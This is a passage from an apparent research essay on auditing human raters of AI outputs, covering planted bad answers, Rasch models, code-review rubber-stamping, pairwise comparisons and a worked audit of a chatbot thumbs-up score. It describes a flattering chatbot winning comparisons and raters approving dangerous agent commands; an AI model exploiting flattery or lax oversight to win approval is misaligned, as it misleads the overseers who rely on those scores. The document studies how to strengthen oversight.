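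The participants were more consistent when they had originally called one response much better (34 of 46, or 74%) than when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29, or 59%). If each person had a settled preference for every pair and expressed it equally reliably each time, the overall agreement rate of 68% would mean that they expressed it about 80% of the time. This is a rough guide, because participants could also call a tie, and with 75 comparisons the true agreement rate could easily be 60% or 75%.

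Even careful raters may be inconsistent when two answers are almost equally good, so the researchers tested their models only on the clear preferences. In *WORLDJEN*, one annotator repeated all 750 comparisons and made the same choice in 89.7% of them, but that annotator co-authored the study and may have cared more about the result than a paid stranger would.

High consistency on a retest means little when approval is high. A rater who approves everything will always repeat her ratings, and one who approves 97% of answers at random will still repeat 94% of her ratings. Retests are therefore more useful for comparisons between two answers than for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, provided that the company swaps the positions of the answers the second time. Otherwise, a rater who always clicks on the left would look perfectly reliable.

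### Separating leniency from quality

A candidate can score well because it is good or because it happened to get lenient raters. The *many-facet Rasch model* tries to separate these. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries that people and AI models marked from one to five on several qualities. For each pair of neighbouring marks, c and c + 1, the model assumes that

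log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

where P is the probability that the rater gives a mark. The summary's quality is θ, the rater's severity is ρ, δ is how hard it is to score highly on the quality in question, and τ is how hard it is to move from mark c to the next. For a single yes-or-no question this reduces to

log-odds of approval = quality − severity

Suppose candidate X has a quality of 1 and candidate Y a quality of 2. A rater with a severity of 0 approves X 73% of the time and Y 88% of the time. A lenient rater with a severity of −2 approves X 95% of the time and Y 98% of the time. If the lenient rater judges only X and the stricter one judges only Y, X wins by 95% to 88%, although Y is better. But if both raters have also rated some other items in common, the model can use those ratings to estimate that their severities differ by 2. After subtracting this difference, it ranks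 Y above X.

This depends on raters scoring some of the same items. If the two raters share no items, and no chain of other raters connects them, the model can't distinguish a lenient rater from a good candidate, because raising X's quality and its only rater's severity by the same amount would leave every prediction unchanged. The model also can't detect leniency that all raters share, because it measures each rater only against the others. If all the raters like flattery, for example, flattery will raise the model's quality estimates.

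The standard model assumes that a lenient rater's few rejections still fall mostly on the worst items. A rater who rubber-stamps, approving 97% of items at random, rejects good and bad items equally often, so her ratings fit the model poorly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that researchers should treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the thing they are measuring, and not adjust the model until the misfit disappears. Raters whose rejections are improbable under the model are a good place to start looking for inattention, but they may include the one expert who noticed an error that everyone else missed. A rater who approves everything won't stand out this way, because extreme leniency would also explain her ratings.

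Common versions of the model also assume that a rater is equally severe with every candidate and from the first item to the last. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that both assumptions may be unrealistic. If raters grow more lenient as they tire and a company always shows its newest version last, the model may overestimate the new version's quality.

### When scores rise and nothing else improves

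If quality is rising, complaints per user and reversed decisions should eventually fall. If they don't, the rise in scores is suspect, although complaints can lag behind quality by months and people complain more when they rely on a product more. A drop in written comments is harder to interpret, because reviewers may be finding fewer faults or may have stopped looking for them.

A software company's experience shows how ambiguous these signs can be. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of merged *pull requests*. These are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague traditionally reviews. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume tripled,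 but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

Review changed a good deal over the study period:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

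The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting. Rubber-stamping would produce this pattern, but the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The share that developers merged was roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, whereas careless approval should have raised it. After He and colleagues adjusted for how busy each developer was, they found that the developer who submitted an AI-written change was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

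This evidence is inconclusive because someone has to notice a fault before undoing a change, and people who don't read the code are less likely to notice. Developers may also repair a bad change instead of undoing it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than similar ones to get from their first human review to merging, but that time includes waiting as well as reading.

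The innocent explanation is that reviewers spent their limited time where it mattered. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found signs of this in open-source projects that merge some changes unreviewed. These projects skipped review for 69% of AI agents' changes to tests but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. But *On Autopilot?* (2026), which also studied open-source projects, found that when people worked with AI, changes from those with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. That is roughly the opposite of what a cautious reviewer would do.

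Counting comments doesn't resolve the disagreement. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by roughly half since early 2024. The share of pull requests with a human review held at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use. The drop in comments might reflect shallower reading, but regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers could have written more comments in total. Bodkin and colleagues caution that neither such changes nor stable figures prove how well people understand the work.

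At the software company, the most useful missing data are defects and production incidents, traced to the pull request that introduced each fault. With these, the company could estimate how often its reviewers approve faulty changes. If reviewers stopped 60 faulty changes in a quarter and approved 40 others that later caused problems, the false approval rate is at least 40%, since some faults will not have surfaced yet. A clear rise in that rate after reviewers' workload doubled would point to rubber-stamping. The issue tracker would show whether the extra bug fixes dealt with new faults, and a record of the files changed in each pull request would help link fixes to the code that needed them. It would also help to know how long reviewers had each change open. If they silently approved mainly small, low-risk changes and spent proportionately longer on larger ones, they were probably choosing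 sensibly which changes to examine closely.

Even then, silent approvals might look safe only because reviewers reserve them for easy changes. The company could avoid this problem by paying experienced engineers to thoroughly review a random sample of silently approved changes, without telling them what the first reviewer decided. Planted items would be a more direct test.

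## Tests that reveal whether raters can still tell good from bad

A company can test raters by planting answers it already knows are good or bad. If it mixes 100 bad answers into a group's ordinary work and the raters reject 14, their false approval rate is about 86%. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command used the same idea, but each tester saw only one planted item, so the results measured the testers as a group and couldn't show whether an individual tester was careful or lucky.

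Even 100 plants leave a good deal of room for chance. If raters catch a share p of n plants, a standard 95% interval for their true catch rate (Wilson's) runs between the two values of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. Fourteen catches in 100 give an interval from about 9% to 22%, so the false approval rate could be anywhere from 78% to 91%. This is precise enough to show that the raters approve most bad work, but a company that wants to judge individuals needs many plants for each of them. Three catches in 20 would fit a true catch rate anywhere from 5% to 36%.

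### Good plants as well as bad ones

A rater who rejects everything catches every bad plant, so the company also has to plant good answers. Suppose raters approve 97 of 100 good plants and 86 of 100 bad ones. Their J is then 0.11, with a 95% interval of

J ± 1.96 × √[t(1 − t)/number of good plants + f(1 − f)/number of bad plants]

or about 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the uncertainty comes from the bad plants, because raters treat the good ones almost uniformly. With these rates, the company would get the most precise estimate from 200 plants by making about two thirds of them bad.

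*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows how a test without harmless documents can mislead. Four AI judges had to spot out-of-date documents using an incomplete record. They missed faults that the record left out, many of which they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record might be wrong or incomplete, three of the four again caught most of the faults they had been missing. But their false alarms on matched harmless documents also rose back to about the level without the record. A test with only faulty documents would have made the warning look like a pure improvement.

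### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have used planted items on a large scale. Their *threat image projection* systems add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if she suspects something. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback screeners get after catching a plant, missing one, or raising an alarm when there was no plant.

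Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. To find out how many plants it takes to tell screeners apart, they repeatedly split each person's plants into two random halves and checked whether the same people did well in both. In the first half-year, about 93 plants per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. If r is the reliability of one test, a test k times as long has a reliability of

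k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling the number of planted items would raise a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

By the last half-year, it took 189 planted images to reach a reliability of 0.7. The average catch rate had risen over the four years, so more screeners were close to the maximum and the images were less able to distinguish between them. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

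They also compared the plants with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who caught more plants were more likely to pass these tests, so the plants measured a useful skill. But screeners caught a smaller share of the smuggled items (79%) than of the plants. Easy plants could likewise help a company identify its best raters but make its estimate of J too high.

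This airport's data can't be used to calculate J, because the system planted only threats. Screeners rejected many ordinary bags for good reasons, such as oversized liquids, so Buser and colleagues couldn't count those rejections as false alarms. Systems that show complete images of prepared bags can include harmless ones, so they can also measure false alarms.

### When raters recognise the plants

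A planted item measures ordinary judgement only if the rater treats it like any other. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that 51 professional screeners judged 34% of 600 planted images to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the weapon onto a bag. Screeners may catch such plants by noticing that the image looks artificial, which wouldn't help them find a real weapon.

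Raters may also spot planted text by its wording. If an editor inserts a false date into a fluent answer but leaves a clumsy sentence around it, raters may notice the sentence and never check the date. The safest answers to plant are bad ones that the chatbot wrote itself. If 15% of its answers are bad, experts have to check about 670 to find 100 bad ones.

Raters can also learn to recognise specific plants. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise in catch rates came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. Screeners saw an average of 345 plants every half-year, or about 2,800 for someone who stayed all four years. The plants came from two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year, so many must have appeared more than once.

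Paid online annotators face the same kind of test, and the planted items are usually called *gold questions*. When the pool is small, workers see the same questions again and flag them, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). Checco, Bates and Demartini add in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who cooperate can exploit the pool's limited size to identify gold questions. A company can check for this by adding new planted items of similar difficulty. If raters catch 40% of the old items and 15% of the new ones, they probably recognise the old ones.

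The frequency of planted bad items matters because people miss a larger share of bad items when they are rare. If half of a test batch is bad, raters may catch far more than they do in ordinary work. The airport added plants to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a rater has to judge about 3,400 items to see 100 plants. Even a few plants make bad items more common than usual, and feedback reminds raters to look for them. Airports want this effect because it keeps screeners alert, but a company that wants to know how its raters normally behave should withhold feedback until the test is over.

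Planting bad answers can also harm people. A company shouldn't give real patients false medical advice to see whether they press thumbs down. To test a score that comes from the public, it would need volunteers or paid testers, and it would have to tell them afterwards which answers were false. These testers may read more carefully than ordinary users.

### Choosing gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should have answers that are known for certain and should look like the rest of the work. They suggest using a few tens, up to about a hundred. Certainty matters because mistakes in the answer key make raters look worse than they are. If 10% of the planted items labeled bad are really good, even a perfect rater will approve them and get a measured J of 0.9.

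Liu and colleagues tested the value of realistic gold questions on 90 annotators, who each chose the safer of two chatbot responses to nine prompts. Two of the prompts were gold questions. For half the annotators, these included an obvious instruction to select a particular response, while the other half saw ordinary-looking questions. Everyone could earn a bonus by getting both right.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong |
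|---|---|---|
| Obvious instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Realistic question | 92.2% | 81.1% |

The realistic questions separated careful annotators from careless ones by 11 points instead of 7. With only 45 people in each group, this 4-point improvement could easily be due to chance. But there is good reason to expect an improvement, since someone can follow an instruction to click on Response 2 without comparing the responses.

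Liu and colleagues find gold questions cheaply by taking the pairs a reward model is most confident about, and suggest that experts then check them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the recorded labels for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. In an audit of approval scores, these pairs are likely to make raters look more discerning than they are, because the most certain pairs are probably also the easiest. A reward model trained on undiscerning raters' labels may also be confidently wrong, so the expert check is essential.

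Paying people for passing the test can encourage them to do only enough to pass. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, annotators choose how much effort to make, and as the number of gold questions grows, their effort gets closer to the minimum that still earns the bonus. A fixed pass mark of 80% may therefore produce many raters who score just over 80%.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* also cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who labels 400 items would get 20. The rule comes from research on combining several workers' answers, where a rough idea of each worker's quality is enough. Twenty questions are too few to estimate one worker's J with any precision.

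### Rating old answers again

Planted items measure how well raters can now tell good answers from bad, but they don't show why a score has risen. To find out, a company can take a random sample of last year's answers, mix them with new ones, hide the dates and model versions, and have its current raters judge them all.

Suppose approval has risen from 92% to 97% since last year. If raters now approve 96% of last year's answers, four of the five points come from a change in the raters. The last point comes from better answers, and it may reflect a large improvement. If J is 0.1, that point means ten more good answers in every hundred.

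A company needs about 550 ratings of old answers in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the approval rate from 92% to 96%. It also needs to keep the original ratings so that it can compare the new ones with them.

A correct answer about the current prime minister may be wrong a year later, so the sample of old answers should leave out questions whose answers have changed. Raters may also recognise an old model by its style, or expect more because they have grown used to a better one. If the company has replaced its raters, the test will measure the difference between the two groups as well as any drift in standards. Having some of the original raters judge answers they haven't seen before helps to separate the two effects. The company should also use a different part of the archive each time, or raters will start to recognise the old answers.

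### A ladder of worse and worse answers

J depends on how bad the bad items are. Raters may catch an answer that recommends drinking bleach and miss one that gets a date wrong. A company can find the smallest fault they notice by making several versions of the same answer, each worse than the last by a known amount, and having raters judge them.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, built such a ladder for AI judges. For each of ten tasks with five requirements, they wrote answers that met more and more of the requirements. When two answers differed by one requirement, three judges picked the better one 61%, 94% and 100% of the time. When the answers differed by all five, every judge always picked the better one. A test with only the largest difference would have made the three judges look equally good.

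A ladder works for thumbs-up ratings too. Suppose answers with no errors get 98% approval, those with one error 97%, those with two 95% and those with four 80%. These raters can tell good answers from terrible ones, but the score would rise only two points if a new model made one error per answer instead of two. Detecting a fall from 98% to 90% takes about 135 ratings at each step, and detecting a fall from 98% to 96% takes about 1,140.

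Each rater should see only one version of an answer, since comparing two could reveal the fault. The versions should also have the same length and style. If the company makes an answer worse by deleting paragraphs, it may learn only that raters prefer long answers.

### Identical answers and swapped positions

A company can test raters who compare pairs of answers by occasionally showing them the same answer twice. Anyone who has read both should call a tie. Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical answers *dark current*, after the faint signal a camera's sensor produces in total darkness.

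Two AI judges each compared 102 pairs of identical items, under neutral and under strict instructions, and neither ever preferred one copy over the other. This doesn't prove that the true rate of false preferences is zero. If it were 2.9%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 102 pairs. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 pairs.

A judge that calls every pair a tie will pass this test but never pick the better answer. One of the judges picked the answer that the benchmark labelled as better 82% of the time under neutral instructions but only 59% of the time under strict ones, where most of its failures were ties. The test therefore needs pairs in which one answer is clearly better, as well as identical pairs.

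Showing raters two different answers twice, with the positions swapped the second time, reveals more than showing them identical answers. A rater who chooses by content picks the same answer both times. One who always clicks on the left picks the same side both times, and one who chooses at random picks the same side in about half of the pairs. Usami and colleagues used this test with 60 pairs of different answers that met the same number of requirements. One small model named a winner every time, and in 58 of the pairs it picked the same position in both orders. The same model had called a tie on all 40 identical pairs, so a test using only identical pairs would have missed this bias.

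These results come from AI models, so we can't use them to estimate how often people do the same. Someone who sees a pair twice in an hour may also remember her first choice and repeat it to appear consistent, so it is better to wait a few days or show the two orders to different people. Anyone who reads identical pairs can easily spot them, so a company should use only a few per rater. If the form has no tie option, even a careful rater has to choose one of the copies, and the test can detect only a preference for one side.

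### Combining privacy with planted items

To test for social pressure, a company can randomly split raters into two groups, promise privacy to one, and give both the same planted good and bad items. If the private group approves fewer bad items and about as many good ones, the raters had noticed faults that they weren't reporting. With about 70 planted bad items per group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false approval rate from 86% to 66%.

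Raters who read carefully and believe the promise may still approve as many bad plants in private if they can't recognise the faults. If the private group approves both good and bad plants less often, that suggests it has simply become stricter.

### A complete audit of a thumbs-up score

The following example uses invented numbers. A company pays 40 raters to give its chatbot's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. Each rates 500 answers a week. Approval is 97%, up from 91% a year ago, and the company wants to use the score to choose between versions and train new ones.

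Experts first check 400 random answers, both to get answers of known quality to plant in the raters' queue and to roughly estimate overall quality. They find 340 good answers and 60 bad ones. If 85% of all answers are good and raters approve 97%, they must approve at least 80% of the bad ones, so J (the approval rate for good answers minus the rate for bad ones) is at most about 0.20.

The experts then insert typical faults into 140 of the good answers, which leaves 200 good and 200 bad test answers. Over the next week, each rater gets five good and five bad test answers among 500 answers, without feedback.

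| Planted answers | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 200 | 197 | 98.5% |
| Bad, written by the chatbot | 60 | 53 | 88% |
| Bad, with an inserted fault | 140 | 123 | 88% |

Raters approved 176 of the 200 bad plants, or 88%, so J is 0.985 − 0.88, or about 0.105. The 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.15, but should be somewhat wider because ratings by the same person aren't independent. Raters treated the inserted faults much like the chatbot's own, which suggests the plants were realistic. These rates imply an overall approval rate of 0.985 × 0.85 + 0.88 × 0.15, or 96.9%, which is very close to the real score.

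Next, the company mixes 600 of last year's answers with 600 new ones. The old answers, which originally scored 91%, now score 96.5%, while the new ones score 97%. Lower standards therefore explain almost all of the rise. The remaining half-point difference has a margin of error of about two points, so the company can't tell whether the chatbot has improved.

It still doesn't know whether the raters miss the faults or are reluctant to report them. In the following weeks it splits them into two groups of 20 and promises one group that only an outside auditor will see their ratings and that the ratings won't affect the chatbot's release or anyone's pay. Each group gets 100 new good planted responses and 100 new bad ones.

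| Group | Good plants approved | Bad plants approved | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 98% | 87% | 0.11 |
| Private | 96% | 61% | 0.35 |

J is 0.24 higher in private, with an interval from about 0.11 to 0.37. Raters notice many of the faults they usually let pass, so the ratings are worth trying to repair. If J had stayed near 0.11 in private, the company would have had little reason to keep paying for these ratings.

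Suppose a new version raises the share of good answers from 85% to 90%. With the J from the first round of plants, the company would need about 15,600 ratings per version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With the private group's J, it would need about 3,900, so its 40 raters could compare the versions in about two working days instead of a week and a half.

But the company can't keep the private conditions unchanged, because it promised that the ratings wouldn't affect a release and now wants to use them to decide on releases. On the freelancing site, anonymous scores began to inflate once they had consequences. So the company stops using the existing score and runs a trial in which managers see only totals, not who gave which rating, and raters know that the totals will help choose between versions. After a month it repeats the planted test with fresh answers. It decides in advance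 to use the new score for choosing versions if the lower end of J's interval is above 0.2, and to discard it if J has fallen back to about 0.1. If the result is in between, the company will plant more answers before deciding.

The company runs one more test before training on the score, because a chatbot in training may find ways to please raters that the current version hasn't tried. It plants 200 bad answers that flatter the user and 200 equally bad ones that don't. If raters approve noticeably more of the flattering ones, the company won't train on the score, even if the score is good enough to choose between versions.

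## Asking raters in a way that separates candidates

The company in the audit can't rely on privacy alone, because even anonymous scores can inflate once they have consequences. It can also ask questions that make it harder to approve everything, or that give raters a reason to read what they're rating.

### Words in place of numbers

Rewording the answer choices is the easiest change, and Garg and Johari tested it well in an experiment on the freelancing site. For 90 days the site randomly assigned employers to different versions of its extra private question, with nearly 10,000 employers per version in the analysis. Some employers rated the freelancer from 0 to 5. Others answered the same question by choosing one of six phrases: "Terrible", "Mediocre", "Good", "Great", "Phenomenal" or "Best possible freelancer!" Another version asked employers how the freelancer compared with others they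 had hired, and another asked how the freelancer compared with their expectations.

The verbal scales deliberately had two negative answers, one neutral and three positive, so an employer could praise adequate work and still give outstanding work a higher rating. On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were fives, compared with no more than 35.8% at the top of the verbal scales.

Garg and Johari attribute this to people's dislike of feeling dishonest. Five stars has come to mean "fine", so giving five to a mediocre freelancer hardly feels like a lie, but calling him the best you have ever hired does. In the model of the reluctant rater, the new wording raises b, the satisfaction of telling the truth. The new wording therefore helps mainly against social pressure and generous habits.

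The numeric scale couldn't have singled out the best freelancers, even if employers had rated the rest honestly. If 80.6% of freelancers get the top mark, employers can't rehire them more than about 1.24 times as often as average (1/0.806), even if they never rehire anyone else. Freelancers rated "Best Freelancer I've Hired" were rehired 1.56 times as often as average, which was possible only because fewer people got that rating.

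One variant of the question added a promise that the answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score, which made almost no difference (an average of 3.78 out of 5 instead of 3.76). Employers may have felt safe already because the question was among the private ones, or they may not have noticed the promise. Another variant shuffled the order of the answers. The average fell to 3.46, and employers tended to favour whichever answer came first, so some of them weren't reading the whole list, which better wording can't fix.

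It's unclear how long the improvement lasts. The verbal ratings didn't visibly inflate during the 90 days, whereas average ratings on a numeric scale that the site introduced in 2007 rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in three months. But employers who rated many freelancers became more generous, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings. Few employers give that many ratings in a season, but the raters in the audit judge 100 answers a day, so their ratings could inflate much sooner. A company should therefore repeat its planted test soon after it changes the wording.

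### Choosing between two answers

Asking raters to choose between two answers goes further, because being equally generous to both doesn't affect the choice. The earlier rater, whose impressions of good and bad answers differ by two points on average, picks a good answer over a bad one 92% of the time, however low she sets her bar for a thumbs up. The table gives the number of judgements a company would need for an 80% chance of detecting that chatbot B is better than chatbot A.

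| Her bar for a thumbs up | J | Thumbs needed, both chatbots | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between good and bad | 0.68 | 340 | 280 |
| Two points lower | 0.16 | 1,000 | 280 |
| Three points lower | 0.02 | 6,900 | 280 |

Each comparison requires reading two answers, so 280 comparisons take as much reading as 560 thumbs ratings. If the rater is strict, the company should probably stick with thumbs ratings, but if she is very lenient, comparisons save it a lot of work. If she doesn't read the answers, neither method will help.

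Comparisons relieve social pressure only if the raters don't know whose work they are looking at. An employee who recognises her colleagues' new model can favour it in a comparison as easily as she can give it a thumbs up.

People also seem to make smaller errors when they compare than when they score. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which scores were often much noisier per judgement than comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports experiments in which people made different errors when they scored than when they compared. Scores may therefore contain less information than comparisons, even though anyone can sort them into a ranking.

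The most relevant recent evidence comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting an email to a client or analysing a deposition. The researchers instructed an AI model to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer to each task, so they knew the intended order. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored each one against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task.

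The researchers pooled the judgements on each task and measured how closely the resulting ranking matched the intended order. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order, was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

The two methods differed much less on single judgements, with comparisons favouring the better answer 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%. Pooling makes the difference look larger. The lawyers compared each pair of quality levels about 17 times per task. If each judgement is right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

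Length may explain much of the lawyers' success, because the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. When Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, with the weaker answer rewritten to be longer than the excellent one, the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The lawyers didn't always choose the longer answer, though, since that would have made them right in almost every original comparison.

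If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the rewriting lowered the excellent answer's win rate by twice as much as its length had raised it. Length had therefore added 13.3 points to the original win rate, half of the 26.7-point drop and about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The two-thirds estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 94%. Longer legal answers may also really be more useful.

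The time saved is also less impressive than it looks. At 240 words a minute, a lawyer can read about 460 words in 1.92 minutes, but in half of the pairs the answers differed in length by roughly 600 words or more, so the longer answer alone would have taken more time than that. The lawyers saw each answer in two comparisons and didn't have to read it in full both times, but many must still have skimmed.

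The study doesn't directly test leniency. Yang and colleagues found no general ceiling effect among the lawyers, whose rubric scores were spread widely over the available range. The rubrics did badly for some other reason, possibly because their criteria covered the wrong things. On about three quarters of the criteria, answers of different quality got the same number of points. The lawyers also never gave a plain thumbs up or thumbs down, so we can't tell from this study how much a company would gain by replacing thumbs ratings with comparisons.

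### What comparisons leave out

A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is any good. Version B could win 90% of its comparisons with version A and still be unfit to release. A company can roughly estimate how good a new version is by checking how often its answers beat ones that experts have already judged just acceptable.

An evaluation can also combine thumbs-up/down ratings with pairwise comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) suggests using thumbs ratings to find the promising candidates, then comparisons to rank them. This avoids comparing bad candidates with each other, which saves many comparisons because ten candidates form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. However, Goldberger and Rudi tested the method only in simulation, and it would filter out few candidates if the rater approves nearly everything in the first stage.

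Comparisons can also reward flattery, sometimes more than thumbs do. Chatbot C, which flatters its users, gives good answers only 60% of the time, against 90% for B. Suppose raters always recognise quality, and prefer the flattering answer only when both answers are good or both are bad. With thumbs, C scores 60% and B scores 90%. In forced comparisons, C wins the 58% of cases in which the answers are equally good and the 6% in which only its own answer is good, so it beats B by 64% to 36%.

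Assuming that flattery decides every close call is extreme, but C would still come out ahead if the flattering answer won more than about 76% of them. Letting raters call a tie helps a lot. If they did so whenever the answers were equally good, B would win 36% of comparisons and C only 6%. There is also some evidence for the worry, since the enthusiastic version of Llama 4 earned its place on Arena's leaderboard entirely through comparisons.

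Finally, comparisons between similar models take many judgements. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for the number a company needs for a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level:

n ≈ 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

If people prefer the new model 56% of the time, the company needs about 731 judgements, not counting ties. At 51% it needs 26,300. Of the Arena model pairs with at least 200 votes that weren't ties, 17.6% were within ten points of an even split. By this formula, a preference that small takes 263 or more votes to detect. A company that finds no winner has often collected too few judgements. Lee also shows that when a model's advantage is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, no choice of prompts will substantially reduce the number of judgements needed.

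Lee suggests estimating the win rate with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements before running a full study. But if a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, which is too wide to show which model is ahead. It's safer to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter and collect enough judgements to detect it.

### Quotas for low marks

A *forced distribution* limits how many items a rater can put in each category. Garg and Johari mention such quotas as a proposed cure for grade inflation in schools, and say employers use similar methods to evaluate staff. They doubt that online platforms should impose quotas on buyers, and their experiment didn't include any, so the case for quotas here rests mostly on arithmetic.

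Suppose a rater gets 50 answers from A and 50 from B and has to reject exactly 20. On average, 15 of A's answers and five of B's are bad. If she rejects those, A scores 70% and B scores 90%, which match their shares of good answers. The quota may also relieve her guilt, because the rule requires her to reject some answers and she only chooses which.

A rater who hasn't read anything can also meet the quota by rejecting 20 answers at random. Both chatbots then score 80%. J is still zero, but the company has lost a warning sign because her approval rate looks much more normal than 97%.

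Quotas also go wrong when batches differ in quality. If one rater judges only A's answers and another judges only B's, the quota gives both chatbots 80%, however carefully the raters read. Small batches differ in quality just by chance. If a fifth of answers are bad on average, a batch of ten contains exactly two bad ones only about 30% of the time. In the other batches, a quota of two forces even a perfect rater to reject good answers or approve bad ones. A company that uses quotas should therefore give each rater a large, random mix of answers from all the candidates.

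### Naming a fault before giving a score

Raters are more likely to read the work if they have to look for faults before scoring it. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues tested this on machine translation in *Error Span Annotation* (2024). Raters first marked every error they found as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view.

The researchers tried this on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and a human, and compared the results with an earlier study in which experts had classified every error. The new method put 94.9% of the pairs of translators in the same order as the experts had. This was as good as a fresh round of expert classification, and it was faster and cheaper. Plain scores did clearly worse, but they came from a different group of raters, which may account for some of the difference. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional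 translators used the method in a large translation competition in 2024.

Raters who were asked to mark errors didn't find them all. One group marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage, a second group marked 1.00, and the experts in the earlier study had marked 3.37. The rankings were still good, presumably because a rater who misses most errors will still find more in a bad translation than in a good one.

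Having raters mark errors before scoring should mainly help with inattention. It may also restrain a lenient rater, who would look inconsistent if she marked three serious errors and then gave a score of 95, but she can avoid looking inconsistent by not marking the errors. Kocmi and colleagues didn't test whether their method reduces leniency.

If raters may say that they found nothing wrong, saying so every time is the quickest way to finish. A company can instead require every rater to name the answer's weakest point, whatever score she gives, so that approving takes as much work as rejecting. But she may have to invent a fault in a perfect answer, so the company shouldn't count these statements as evidence of errors.

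This would be hard to ask of the public. In an online experiment in *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025), 97% of participants rated the task they had just completed, but they were asked immediately and rating took almost no effort. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which even a small cost of giving feedback made people significantly less likely to give it. If most users ignored the longer form, the company would mainly hear from people with strong feelings.

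### Asking less often

When raters approve by reflex, a company can ask for approval only on decisions that matter. A coding assistant could ask about a whole plan instead of every command, or an automatic filter could send only the risky commands to a person. Such a filter would also make bad commands a larger share of what the person sees, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 commands are dangerous, and a filter forwards 2,000 commands, including 90 of the dangerous ones. At ten seconds per command, a programmer now reaches a dangerous command after less than four minutes of reading on average, instead of almost three hours. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands. If the programmer caught the same share without the filter, she will now stop more dangerous commands as long as she catches more than about 15%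 of those it forwards. The filter lets ten dangerous commands through unreviewed, but she would probably have missed most of those anyway.

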